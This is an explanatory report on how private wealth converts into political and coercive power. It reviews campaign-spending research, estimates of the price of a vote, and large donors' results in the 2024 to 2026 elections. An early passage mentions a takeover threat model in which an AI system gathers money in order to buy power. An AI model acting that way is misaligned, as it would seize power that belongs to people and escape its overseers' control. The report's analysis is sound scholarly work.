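# How Far Private Wealth Can Buy Political and Coercive Power

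## What does it mean to turn money into power?

Turning money into power means using private wealth to gain a say over political decisions or command over armed force. Rich people have tried it with campaign donations, advertisements, lobbyists, bribes, their own candidacies and hired soldiers. Scholars disagree about how much power the rich gained this way, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because the word "power" is imprecise. In everyday speech, it can mean that a donor gets a meeting with a minister, changes the minister's mind or can give the minister orders.

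In this report, political power is the ability to change who holds office or what officials decide. Coercive power is the ability to compel people by force or a credible threat of force. Governments usually have both, but a private person can have one without the other. For example, a newspaper owner who can end a minister's career commands no troops, and a gang leader who can clear a street with threats may have no say over the government's budget.

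The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because in some arguments about its dangers, an AI system or its owners first earn a fortune and then use it to buy power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales presents the argument that AI systems with quite different goals might all try to acquire money because it helps with almost any goal, though he does not fully endorse it.

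### Access, influence and control

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the standard definition of power in 1957: A has power over B when A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The international relations scholar David Baldwin, who builds his own account on this definition in *Power and International Relations*, reports that no rival is as widely accepted. Philosophers call this power-over and distinguish it from power-to, which Bales describes as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. A fortune clearly gives its owner a lot of power-to, but it is harder to say how much power-over it gives.

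Suppose a café owner wants the town council to let her put tables on the pavement. She pays $200 for a seat at a councillor's fundraising dinner and gets ten minutes to explain her plan. She has bought access, which is the chance to put a case to an official and may or may not change the decision. If the councillor already meant to vote yes, she gained access but no power in Dahl's sense.

If instead he was leaning against the plan, but votes for it after learning from her that the tables would leave room for wheelchairs, she has had influence, because he would otherwise have voted against it. He still made up his own mind, and next month he may vote against her on parking charges. Control would mean that she can count on his vote whatever he thinks of the plan, perhaps because he rents his shop from her and fears losing the lease.

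Influence and control differ in degree. Baldwin calls the probability that one party can affect another's behaviour "weight". A country with a 90 percent chance of getting its way in trade talks is, other things equal, more powerful than one with a 30 percent chance. A café owner who raises the odds of a yes vote from 40 to 55 percent has some influence. If she can raise them to 95 percent, and do it again next month on a different question, she is close to control. Baldwin mostly treats power, influence and control as interchangeable, though he grants that some purposes call for separating them. The distinction matters for money in politics because a donor can buy a great deal of access without getting much else.

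### Why power needs a scope and a domain

Even if the café owner completely controlled one councillor, she would have only one of the council's nine votes, and no council can lower her income tax. Baldwin calls these two limits domain and scope. Domain is the set of people subject to someone's power, and scope is the part of their behaviour it covers. A claim that a billionaire "has power" is incomplete without both. Jack Nagel, a political scientist whom Baldwin quotes, compared such claims to saying that something "causes" without naming an effect.

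Strong countries often fail to get their way against weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin thought this was probably because analysts had counted the wrong resources, just as a player with a superb bridge hand will lose money if the game is poker. He distrusted the common explanation that the strong side had the resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. An analyst who overestimated a country's strength could always blame the defeat on its leaders, so no defeat would show that the estimate was wrong.

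Rich candidates sometimes lose elections because their advertisements were poor or their consultants were incompetent. But people can blame these things after any defeat, and those who do so first never have to ask whether the same money, better spent, could have won the race.

### Is money the exception?

Fungibility is the ease with which a resource useful in one area can produce results in another, and money seems to work everywhere. The same euro can pay for a haircut or a book, and the buyer need not specify what the money is for or who will receive it. Baldwin expected money to rank near the top of any list of fungible power resources, along with time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises.

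Money is fungible in markets because sellers there have agreed to take it. Baldwin argued in *Money and Power* (1971) that even purchasing power is a relation between people, and that money is only one means of bringing it about. Robinson Crusoe, even with a chest of gold, would have had no purchasing power until Friday arrived. There are also things ordinary buyers can't buy however much money they have, and Baldwin's examples were atomic bombs, nerve gas and certain kinds of friendship.

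Politics also lacks a currency of its own, so people exchange political favours by something close to barter. Baldwin asked his readers to imagine an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, in which each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People invented money to avoid that problem, but they have no equivalent for political favours. The authority a buyer might obtain is also narrow. A police officer may do certain things in certain places, and a president in a constitutional state has more powers, but they are still limited. A donor who wins over one official therefore gets the use of one office, which he cannot spend elsewhere as he could spend cash. Baldwin suspected that the lack of a political currency helps to protect limited government, and doubted that people would want one even if they could have it.

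A resource can even hurt the person who uses it in the wrong setting. Baldwin's example was a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatens the voters with nuclear attack. Money can backfire in more ordinary ways, as when a bribe offered to an honest inspector gives her the evidence she needs to report the briber.

Some theorists of international relations, including Kenneth Waltz, have suggested that power resources become more fungible as the amount grows. If that held for money, a very large fortune would differ in kind from a modest one. Baldwin rejects the idea because, although rich people can buy more things than poor people, their dollars are no more fungible. He is right about what "fungible" means, but his argument leaves open whether some political assets, such as a television network, come only in units that only the very rich can afford.

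### Five limits on what money can buy

Attempts to turn money into power fail for many reasons, which can be grouped under five limits. The grouping is original to this report, and a single attempt can run into several limits at once.

Returns diminish once a buyer has done the useful things. For example, voters learn that a candidate exists from her first leaflet, but they throw away the ninth and tenth.

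Spending by opponents cancels some of the influence that remains. Suppose a supermarket chain and an association of small shopkeepers each hire a lobbyist to argue about Sunday opening hours. Both lobbyists do good work and the law stays as it was, but neither side dares to stop paying.

Many political deals are unenforceable, so the seller can take the money and not deliver. For example, a developer might pay a councillor to support a new housing estate, only for the councillor to vote against it. The developer cannot sue, because no court would enforce the promise and suing would mean admitting to bribery. If the councillor has to vote before being paid, the developer could similarly refuse to pay.

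The law forbids some purchases. A rich man may buy his neighbour's house but not his neighbour's vote, and the philosopher Michael Walzer calls such forbidden purchases blocked exchanges. These sales can still happen, but those involved risk prison, and the ban deters sellers who fear losing their jobs.

The last limit is that whoever commands force can seize the money. If a merchant hires armed guards to watch his strongroom and nobody else in the building has a gun, the guards could take its contents, which are worth more than their wages. A government has similar power over every fortune within its borders, since it can freeze the accounts and arrest the owner.

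### What one more dollar achieves

Arguments about money in politics often go wrong because one side is thinking of the average return and the other of the marginal return. The average return is the total effect of the money divided by the number of dollars spent. The marginal return is the effect one more dollar would have. In a hypothetical example, a mayoral candidate's campaign spends $300,000 in three equal instalments.

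| Total spent | Votes gained by the latest $100,000 | Total votes gained | Average votes per $1,000 | Votes per $1,000 from the latest instalment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| $200,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 30 | 10 |
| $300,000 | 200 | 6,200 | about 21 | 2 |

Her spending gained her 6,200 votes, an average of about 21 per $1,000, but the latest instalment brought in only 2 per $1,000, and the next will probably do worse. If she is 1,000 votes behind, another $100,000 will not close the gap.

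Spending with a low marginal return can still be worthwhile. Had she won by 150 votes, the last instalment would have decided who became mayor. Elections have a threshold, so a small change in votes can have a large effect on power in a close race and almost none otherwise. The marginal return is the right measure for someone who can already fund an ordinary campaign and wants to know what a fortune would add.

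### Why the bigger spender usually wins

The table assumes that we know how many votes each instalment gained, but in real elections nobody observes that directly. The public record shows who spent more and who won, and the bigger spender very often wins. In 2020 the top spender won 88 percent of races for the US Congress, according to Truthout's *Top Campaign Spenders Won 88 Percent of 2020 Races* (2020), with a higher rate in the House of Representatives than in the Senate. For 2024, Creative Classrooms' teaching page *How often does the top spending candidate win election?* gives about 94 percent for the House and 88 percent for the Senate.

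These figures do not show that the spending caused the wins. Donors prefer to back likely winners, so a strong candidate collects both more money and more votes. A popular member of Congress will usually outspend and beat an unknown opponent, and might well have won even if neither had spent a dollar.

*The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (Jacobson, 1990) describes a pattern found repeatedly since usable data began in 1972, in which incumbents who spent more got fewer votes and were more likely to lose. This happens because incumbents raise and spend more when a strong challenger threatens them, and strong challengers take votes. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* similarly reports that campaigns spend more as the margin of victory shrinks.

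Money affects the expected vote, and the expected vote affects money. Jacobson explained that a simple statistical comparison may therefore exaggerate what challengers gain from spending and understate what incumbents gain. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno had tried to correct for this in 1988. They replaced an incumbent's actual spending with an estimate that drew on what the same person had spent two years before, reasoning that past spending reflects an inclination to raise money rather than the current threat. By that method, a dollar did about as much for incumbents as for challengers. Jacobson objected that the earlier spending also depended on how dangerous the challenger was at the time, and when he repeated the analysis for five election years, he found roughly equal effects only in 1978. He doubted that any such substitute could work, because nearly everything that affects donations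 also affects votes. He instead used a poll that had followed the same voters through the 1986 campaign, and found that changes of mind in the final six weeks were much more closely related to the challenger's spending than to the incumbent's.

Brown (2009) found that candidates who paid for their own campaigns gained far less from an extra dollar than candidates who spent other people's money. If advertisements won the votes, it should matter little who paid for them. Brown inferred that success at fundraising is mainly a sign of a viable candidate, and that the link between spending and votes is largely spurious. That may go too far, since self-funded candidates could be weaker in other respects, which would make their money look less effective than it is.

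Not all donors choose candidates by their chances of winning. Miller, writing after the 2020 elections, describes ideological donors who send money to the opponents of incumbents they dislike, in races that independent groups may pass over. To isolate the effect of money, researchers need spending that rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the expected result. Donations made out of anger come a little closer to that than most, but the incumbents who provoke them are not a random sample.

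## How many votes does campaign spending buy?

To estimate how campaign spending affects votes, researchers have looked for differences in spending that are unrelated to the expected result. They have used rematches, candidates' personal wealth, the borders of television markets and a Supreme Court ruling. Most conclude that money wins some votes, though fewer than pundits and politicians tend to assume, and that it helps little-known candidates most.

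### Challengers and incumbents

Jacobson (1978), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, compared spending with results in the House and Senate races of 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending had a much greater effect than incumbents'. He thought this was because voters knew the incumbent before the campaign began, while the challenger had to pay to become known. Surveys from the same two elections, which asked voters to recall the candidates, supported this explanation.

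Most later studies use some version of one equation. Milyo (2013), in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition*, gives it in roughly this form:

incumbent's vote share = a + b₁ × log(incumbent's spending) + b₂ × log(challenger's spending) + other known factors + error

The researcher estimates b₁ and b₂, which measure how strongly each side's spending moves the vote. Because the equation uses logarithms, doubling a candidate's spending has the same effect at any level. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 wins as many votes as going from $1 million to $2 million, so each extra dollar does less than the one before. Challengers usually spend less than incumbents, so their next dollar may do more even if spending follows the same equation for both, which offers another explanation for Jacobson's result.

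Nobody has a good measure of qualities such as charm, so they remain in the error term, and the estimated effect of spending can still include votes that the candidate won through personal appeal.

### Rematches

Suppose a challenger runs against the same congressman twice. She spends $200,000 the first time and gets 42 percent of the vote, then spends $400,000 and gets 43 percent. Her charm, his record and the district's party loyalties were about the same both times, so they can't explain the extra point.

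Levitt's *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) applied this reasoning to House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. His estimates of the effect of challengers' spending were about a tenth of those in earlier studies. He called the effect of spending "extremely small" regardless of which candidate spent the money, and Milyo notes that Levitt could not rule out an effect of zero. Milyo repeated the analysis in 1998 with more years of data and reached much the same conclusion.

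Rematches are unusual, however. A beaten challenger is more likely to run again if she came close or expects a better year, and her donors may expect one too. In a 2009 study, Thomas Stratmann followed House districts instead of pairs of candidates, so he didn't have to rely on rematches. He also adjusted for the price of advertising, since the same sum buys far more airtime in some districts than in others. He too found that spending had a small effect, similar for challengers and incumbents.

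### Using candidates' wealth

Another method uses an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes how much a candidate spends but has no other effect on the vote. For example, a candidate who inherited a fortune can spend more than one who did not, and if voters don't care about the inheritance itself, any extra votes must come from the spending. The researcher therefore uses only the part of each candidate's spending that the outside influence predicts.

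Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes Using Instrumental Variables*, used candidates' wealth in this way, along with the amount spent on the race for the state's other Senate seat. He found that an extra dollar raised vote share about as much for incumbents as for challengers. In an average Senate race, the incumbent's spending advantage raised their vote share by 6 percent. Gerber concluded that significantly more incumbents might lose if both sides spent the same amount.

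Gerber's result depends on the assumption that wealth affects votes only through spending, which is doubtful. A candidate who made her money by building a well-known local company may win votes because of the company. The result is also hard to reconcile with Brown's finding that candidates' own money brings in few votes. Milyo adds that Gerber did not adjust for lasting differences between states, such as the strength of the local parties, which could affect both spending and votes.

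### What an extra million dollars does in a House race

Milyo, a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, applied all three sets of estimates to the 76 closest House races of 2012. Challengers spent about $1.7 million on average, and outside groups spent another $2.2 million on their behalf. The table gives the predicted gain in a challenger's vote share, in percentage points.

| Estimates from | Extra $5,000 | Extra $100,000 | Extra $1 million |
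|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.176 |
| Stratmann | 0.004 | 0.078 | 0.708 |
| Gerber | 0.007 | 0.147 | 1.32 |

A political action committee could give a candidate at most $5,000. In a district where 200,000 people vote, that would win between 2 and 14 votes. An extra $1 million would win between about 350 and 2,640 votes, at roughly $380 to $2,800 per vote.

Milyo describes a near-consensus that spending has a modest to negligible effect. That is fair for a $5,000 donation, but at $1 million the highest estimate is more than seven times the lowest, and a gain of 1.3 points would decide many close races. The same figures imply that doubling all the money behind a typical challenger, from $3.9 million to $7.8 million, would add about half a point by Levitt's estimates and four points by Gerber's.

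The predictions are also based on old elections. Spending has grown since then, and a logarithmic equation automatically gives each additional dollar a smaller effect as total spending rises. If campaigns have become better at using money, the table understates what they gain from it. Milyo also had to assume that a dollar spent by an outside group is as effective as one spent by the candidate, which nobody had tested.

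He had earlier examined House incumbents whose spending changed because they gained or lost power on a committee, or because Congress changed the rules on fundraising. These changes significantly increased incumbents' spending but had no net effect on their vote share. The money may have been useless, or the incumbents may have campaigned less hard once they had more of it, since a safe member of Congress gains little by turning a comfortable win into a landslide.

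### Television on either side of a county line

American television allows a cleaner test because campaigns buy advertisements for a whole media market at once. Nielsen, the company that measures audiences, assigns almost every county to a single market, and federal rules require cable companies to carry that market's local stations. Two similar neighboring counties can therefore see very different campaign advertising if they are in different markets.

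Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois, each with about 22,000 people and similar incomes. Fayette is in the St. Louis television market, which also serves voters in Missouri, a closely fought state in 2008. In the last sixty days of that year's campaign, stations in the St. Louis market aired thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

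Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, compared pairs of counties like these in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. They made 5,924 such comparisons and used Nielsen's records of how many advertisements the average adult in each market had seen. Border counties hold on average about 5 percent of a market's population, so campaigns have little reason to plan their advertising around them. Differences in the counties' income, population and other measured traits explained less than 1 percent of the variation in advertising between neighbours.

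In the raw data, places with more advertising had higher turnout. The relationship almost disappeared when Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring places, because campaigns had advertised most where people were likely to vote anyway. Advertising did affect vote shares when one side ran more of it. When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other (one standard deviation), the gap between their vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point in the first candidate's favour.

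Across the three elections, seeing one more advertisement for the Democrat changed the behaviour of about 3 in every 10,000 people who were not already going to vote for him. All of the Democrat's advertising together changed the behaviour of about 1.1 percent of these people. The Republican's advertising did the same for about 0.4 percent of those not already going to vote Republican. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that a viewer would need to see about 500 advertisements to match the effect other researchers found for access to Fox News. Someone rich enough to own a channel may therefore have more influence than someone who buys advertising on it.

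### Why little-known candidates gain more

Political scientists later extended the border comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from the presidency down to state treasurer. They measured each side's advantage in the number of advertisements aired during the last two months of the campaign. They also tracked changes over time within every county that had data. The ranges below come from these two methods.

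| Office | Gain in vote share from airing 100 more advertisements than the opponent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| President | about 0.02 |
| US Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| US House | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

The most likely reason is that voters know little about candidates for lower offices. Almost everyone in national surveys could rate the presidential candidates, but between 20 and 40 percent could not rate candidates for the House or Senate. In another survey, nearly half could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were. An advertisement may be the only thing a voter ever hears about a candidate for state treasurer, while a presidential advertisement reaches voters who have heard years of news and already hold firm opinions.

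Advertising also taught voters more about less familiar candidates. The same number of extra advertisements reduced "don't know" answers about seven times as much in Senate races as in presidential races, and about sixteen times as much in House races. Jacobson proposed much the same explanation for challengers forty years earlier.

Researchers still disagree about whether advertisements change people's minds or change who votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti favour the turnout explanation. They used the addresses and voting records of millions of registered voters to compare party supporters living near each other on opposite sides of a market border. Ten more advertisements per person for the Democrat raised turnout among registered Democrats, relative to registered Republicans, by roughly 0.8 points. Suppose each party has a third of the population, and nine in ten of its supporters who vote choose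 its candidate. Each additional Democratic voter then adds an average of 0.8 votes to the Democratic lead, because one in ten votes Republican. The lead should therefore grow by 0.8 × 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.2 points. They had measured an increase of 0.165 points, so turnout could account for all of it.

This explanation works less well for the lower offices. A Democrat who votes because of advertising will usually vote for the party's other candidates too, so advertising for one race should help the party in the others. The border comparison for 2000 to 2018 found no such spillover. It also found no link between a party's overall advertising advantage and its turnout, but that test combined advertisements for all offices, so it could have missed an effect specific to presidential campaigns. Persuasion is the better explanation for the lower offices, and the question remains open for the presidency.

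### Why field experiments find almost nothing

In a field experiment, researchers choose at random which voters a campaign will contact, so voters' existing opinions cannot explain later differences between those contacted and the rest. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined nearly fifty such experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in general elections is zero. *The Price of Votes*, a USC Schaeffer Center article on advertising in the 2016 presidential election, reports this result and suggests one way that real campaigns could still persuade voters. A typical experiment may deliver far less than the dozens of advertisements that a voter sees in a contested state, and running more experiments of the same size would not show the effect of seeing dozens.

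The experiments also provide little evidence about television advertising, and Kalla and Broockman themselves wanted more. There is fairly strong evidence, however, that canvassing and mail persuade hardly anyone in a general election.

*Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* cites two studies as evidence that the effects of campaign spending can fade within days. In one, Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomly varied when a real advertising campaign started in 18 media markets, eleven months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas. The advertisements moved voters' opinions considerably, but the effect had almost vanished within one to two weeks. An experiment that measures opinions a month later could therefore find no effect even if the advertisements had worked. Similarly, most of the support a campaign gains in September may be gone by November.

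Small effects are also hard to detect. An experiment that compares 10,000 contacted voters with 10,000 others has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, while the effects in the border comparisons are fractions of a point. Combining many experiments reduces the error, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The small doses and the scarcity of television experiments probably matter more.

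Some experiments have found that campaigning affected votes where there was little other campaigning. In experiments published in 2004, Gerber tested partisan mail in several kinds of race, and Milyo reports that it generally won votes. It had no significant effect in the only US House general election he tested, which is consistent with diminishing returns.

The article on 2016 is sceptical about television advertising. Its author and a collaborator used a survey that followed several thousand people for 17 weeks, and over half of them barely changed their views between July and November. Hillary Clinton had outspent Donald Trump almost everywhere the researchers could check, but her advantage was largest early on. If spending mattered much, opinions should have differed between the early and late parts of the campaign. The researchers called the evidence for persuasion quite weak, though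 they had processed only about half of the advertising invoices. A survey of this size would also be unlikely to detect a shift of half a point.

### The case for larger effects

In *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* (2016), Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen argue that political scientists have underrated the influence of money. They gathered more complete spending records than earlier researchers had used and compared money with votes in every House and Senate election from 1980 to 2014. The relationship was close to a straight line in each election.

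Donors' preference for likely winners could produce such a line even if the money achieved nothing. To address this reverse causation, Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen use a statistical model with a "latent" instrumental variable, a hidden influence on spending that the model infers from patterns in the data. Gerber instead used observable influences on spending, such as a candidate's fortune. A latent instrument is useful when no observable one exists, but critics can't check whether it affects votes other than through spending. The border comparisons deserve more weight because anyone can see which counties are compared and look for other differences between them.

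A court ruling provided stronger evidence for large effects. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, which also ended limits on state campaigns in 26 states. The majority reasoned that candidates raise more money because they are popular. Harvey (2019), in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?*, pointed out that if this were true, lifting the limits should not have changed any results.

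She compared the states that lost their limits with states that had none. Between 1974 and 1976, the average Republican vote share in state legislative races rose by almost 5 points in the first group and stayed level in the second. In races for governor, it rose by almost 4 points in the first group and stayed level in the second. More Republicans and fewer Democrats also ran for the legislature in the states that lost their limits.

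These changes are much larger than the effects of advertising, perhaps because money also affects who runs. A party that finds candidates for seats it used to leave uncontested gains votes without changing anyone's mind. A large campaign fund can also scare off opponents before its owner spends any of it. Studies that compare two candidates on the ballot miss both effects.

Harvey had no usable records of state campaign spending from the period, so her results can't be turned into a price per vote. The 1974 election came three months after Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate and went badly for Republicans, so some of their gains in 1976 may have been a recovery that happened to be stronger in the states with limits. Harvey found that those states had not been moving towards the Republicans beforehand, and her results generally held when she left out the South. These checks make that explanation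 less likely but don't rule it out.

### Outside the United States

Most of this research is American, and its results may not apply to countries with several parties, strict spending limits or less familiar candidates. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte studied whether the effect of spending in French and British elections between 1993 and 2017 depended on the type of election, the party and the electoral setting. They found that the price of a vote varied. Abel François, Michael Visser and Lionel Wilner used French reforms of political finance to study the effect of spending, which the title of their 2022 paper, *The petit effect of campaign spending on votes*, describes as small.

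Political advertising seems to have larger effects in newer democracies. Spenkuch and Toniatti mention a few well-designed studies that found large effects there, including one on elections for governor in Brazil. They also describe an experiment in Italy, where Chad Kendall, Tommaso Nannicini and Francesco Trebbi worked with a mayor to send voters randomly chosen campaign messages. Messages about his personal merits raised his support by about 4.1 points, though they had a smaller effect by post than by phone. That is a large effect for one round of messages, and it fits the American evidence that new information matters most in local races.

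### The price of a vote

Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that advertising changed about 2.2 million voting decisions in the 2008 presidential election, equal to roughly 1 percent of the 206 million people eligible to vote. The two candidates spent about $366 million on television advertisements for the general election, or about $170 per changed decision.

Many of those decisions cancelled out because both candidates were advertising. If Barack Obama had cut his advertising to the level of his opponent, John McCain, Obama's lead would have shrunk by a little over half a million votes. Dividing the combined $366 million by that number gives a price of up to about $700 per vote of net change.

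In the data for 2000 to 2018, advertising appears to cost about $365 per vote in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. Direct mail and good commercial phone banks cost about $100 to $200 for each additional vote. Door-to-door canvassing and volunteer phone banks cost only $30 to $50, but a campaign can't expand them indefinitely.

Suppose two million people vote in a Senate race and one candidate is heading for defeat by 10,000 votes, or half a percentage point. She would win if just over 5,000 of her opponent's supporters switched to her. At $200 a vote, that would cost about $1 million in extra advertising. If the new votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, she would need twice as many, which would cost about $2 million. A serious Senate campaign could afford either sum.

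Now suppose that she is 100,000 votes behind, or five points. By the same calculation, she would need to convert 50,000 voters at a total cost of $10 million, but this estimate is much less reliable. It assumes that her opponent does not respond and that the last advertisement works as well as the first. The data show little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes of advertising, but they include few cases in which one candidate advertised far more than the other, because opponents usually match each other. She would also have to raise her share of the vote by 2.5 points, while in Senate races, going from an extreme disadvantage in advertising to an extreme advantage moved the vote by only about 1 point.

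A presidential election can be decided by a small number of votes too. In 2016 Trump's combined margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin was 77,759 votes. At $365 each, Clinton could have bought that many for about $28 million, and she would have needed fewer if they came from Trump's supporters. She reportedly spent almost twice as much as he did over the whole campaign, but in the last few weeks her campaign aired more advertisements in Omaha than in Michigan and Wisconsin combined. Spending more in the three states might have made her president, but her campaign would have had to know beforehand that they would decide the election.

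## What happened when the very rich spent hundreds of millions?

Most of the estimates so far come from campaigns with ordinary budgets. Since 2020, a few very rich people have each spent more than $200 million on elections. Three of them ran for office and lost, and in 2026 the country's largest donor lost the race on which he spent the most. That year, California billionaires and their allies outspent the supporters of a tax on billionaires' wealth by more than ten to one, and the tax failed.

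These cases involve far larger sums than the comparisons between neighbouring counties, but they are weaker evidence because nobody can observe the same elections without the money. Without it, the losers might have lost by more and the winners might still have won.

### Elon Musk's spending, 2024 to 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and is the world's richest person, spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to El Cronista's *Worst investment ever* (2026). Most of it went to America PAC, a super PAC he had founded to help elect Donald Trump. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or, in most respects, coordinate their spending with them.

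In March 2024 the Federal Election Commission made an exception for canvassing. ABC News explained in *Elon Musk's PAC spent an estimated $200 million to help elect Trump* that this allowed Trump's campaign to leave much of its canvassing to America PAC, which concentrated on people who rarely vote. The campaign spent the savings on advertising.

Trump won, but Ron DeSantis had relied on a similar outside group in the Republican primary and lost badly to him after it spent $130 million. Besides giving money, Musk appeared at rallies and owned the social media platform X, which had dropped many of the rules that once restricted Trump.

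The next major election Musk spent on was the April 2025 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Groups he funded spent more than $21 million backing the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). Schimel lost by about ten points. A memo from one of the groups, which ABC News obtained for *Musk still plans a major role in midterm elections*, showed that Schimel had trailed by double digits earlier in the race, gained ground after negative advertising and then fallen back.

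Musk's team knew the race would be difficult. A donor who enters races his side is already losing will have a poor record even if his money helps every time. Musk's involvement may also have turned some Wisconsin voters against Schimel, because Democrats campaigned against Musk himself, who was then leading Trump's effort to cut the federal government.

Musk said in May 2025 that he would spend much less on politics, but then spent more than ever. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts his spending on the 2026 midterms at $445.6 million, while CNBC counted $474 million. CNBC's total includes donations to state as well as federal groups. Both totals stop in mid-October, so he probably spent more.

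Nearly half of the money went to races in Texas. In September, Musk gave $75 million and then $83 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. Barrett (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas* that the day after each gift, the super PAC passed the same amount to a group supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate. Musk gave an estimated total of $212 million to support Paxton, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico, 55.1 percent to 43 percent, with nearly all the votes counted. Musk also gave $5 million to the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who lost to Gina Hinojosa.

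The earlier estimate of about $200 a vote comes from Senate races with far less advertising, so it is weak evidence that $212 million would have won more than a million votes. Even the most lopsided advertising in those races moved a candidate's share by only about one point. If Musk's money had the same effect for Paxton, it reduced his losing margin from 14 points to 12, a change that could have decided a close race.

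Opponents' spending also mattered. Talarico raised $64 million in the third quarter of 2026, against Paxton's $18 million, so some of Musk's money only made up for Paxton's weak fundraising. All sides together spent more than $500 million on advertising, including about $239 million from outside groups backing Paxton.

Schleifer, in *How Elon Musk frittered away nearly US$500 million on the midterms*, points to late advertising, a strategy that relied heavily on turnout, and doubts inside Musk's operation. These may have been mistakes, but they seem unlikely to account for all of a 12-point gap.

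Across the country, including Texas, Republicans lost at least 29 of the 44 federal races in which America PAC spent money. The PAC spent nearly $87 million on the 44 races, more than $80 million of it on those Republicans lost. Republicans generally had a bad year, with rising prices, a war with Iran and an unpopular president, and they lost both chambers of Congress. A fairer test of Musk's money would compare Republicans who received his help with Republicans in similar districts who did not.

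The $474 million hardly mattered to Musk financially. Barrett calculates that it was about 0.05 percent of his wealth, equivalent to $200 for someone with $400,000. The spending may harm him more politically. Talarico told voters that Musk was trying to buy Texas, and Hinojosa, who won the governorship, also campaigned against Musk. The governor's office has overseen more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives for his companies, and Hinojosa has promised to freeze approvals of new data centres until the legislature adds protections.

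Some political scientists think winning races is the wrong measure of a donor's influence. Alex Keena, interviewed in *He basically gets to steer a political party* (Rogelberg 2026), argues that large donors mainly influence which subjects a party talks about. Republicans may pay more attention to Musk because they want his next donation, but the 2026 results can't confirm this, and a party out of power in Congress has less to offer him.

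### Candidates who paid for themselves

Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion of his own money on his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. He won only in American Samoa and withdrew after about a hundred days. In 2026 the billionaire Tom Steyer spent $216 million of his own money on a failed campaign for governor of California.

The political scientist Jennifer Steen studied less extreme cases in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* (2006). She found, as Brown did later, that candidates gained less from their own money than from money they raised.

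Rick Jackson's 2026 campaign for governor of Georgia shows more clearly where a candidate's own money helps. Jackson, a healthcare billionaire, was little known when he entered the Republican primary in February. Bluestein (2026) reported in *How Rick Jackson spent $220M trying to become Georgia’s governor* that he had spent about $220 million by late October, more than $200 million of it his own. Nearly $165 million went to television advertising.

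Rick Jackson had put more than $80 million into his campaign by the first round of Georgia's Republican primary for governor in May, but he finished second to the lieutenant governor, Burt Jones, who had lent his own campaign $16 million. Jackson won the June runoff, although Trump and the state's popular governor, Brian Kemp, had both endorsed Jones. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Rick Jackson topples Burt Jones, wins GOP nod for governor* (2026) calls this one of the biggest upsets in the state's recent history. An anonymous group had also spent about $20 million attacking Jones, and Jackson denied funding it.

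Jackson said he would not have been competitive without the money, because nobody knew him. This fits the evidence that advertising helps unfamiliar candidates most. Advertising can also have more effect in a primary, because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates of the same party.

Jackson's money did less in the general election. He spent nearly $100 million between the start of August and 20 October, but a late poll showed him tied with the Democrat, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and she won, as CBS News reported in *Keisha Lance Bottoms to make history as Georgia's first woman governor*. Most voters had already heard of Jackson by then, and many would have been reluctant to vote against their usual party. The national swing against Republicans may also have cost him the race, so his defeat doesn't prove that this spending had no effect.

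Jackson's fortune still narrowed voters' choice. Chris Carr, the state's attorney general, also ran in the primary but had little money, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How much for that Georgia Governor's Mansion?* (2026) concludes that he never really had a chance. The two best-funded candidates took the first two places. A rich candidate who loses can therefore still affect who governs by keeping others off the final ballot.

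### The AI industry's money in 2026

Two political networks with money from the AI industry took opposite sides in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which receives money from the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit gives these figures for the two groups.

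| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

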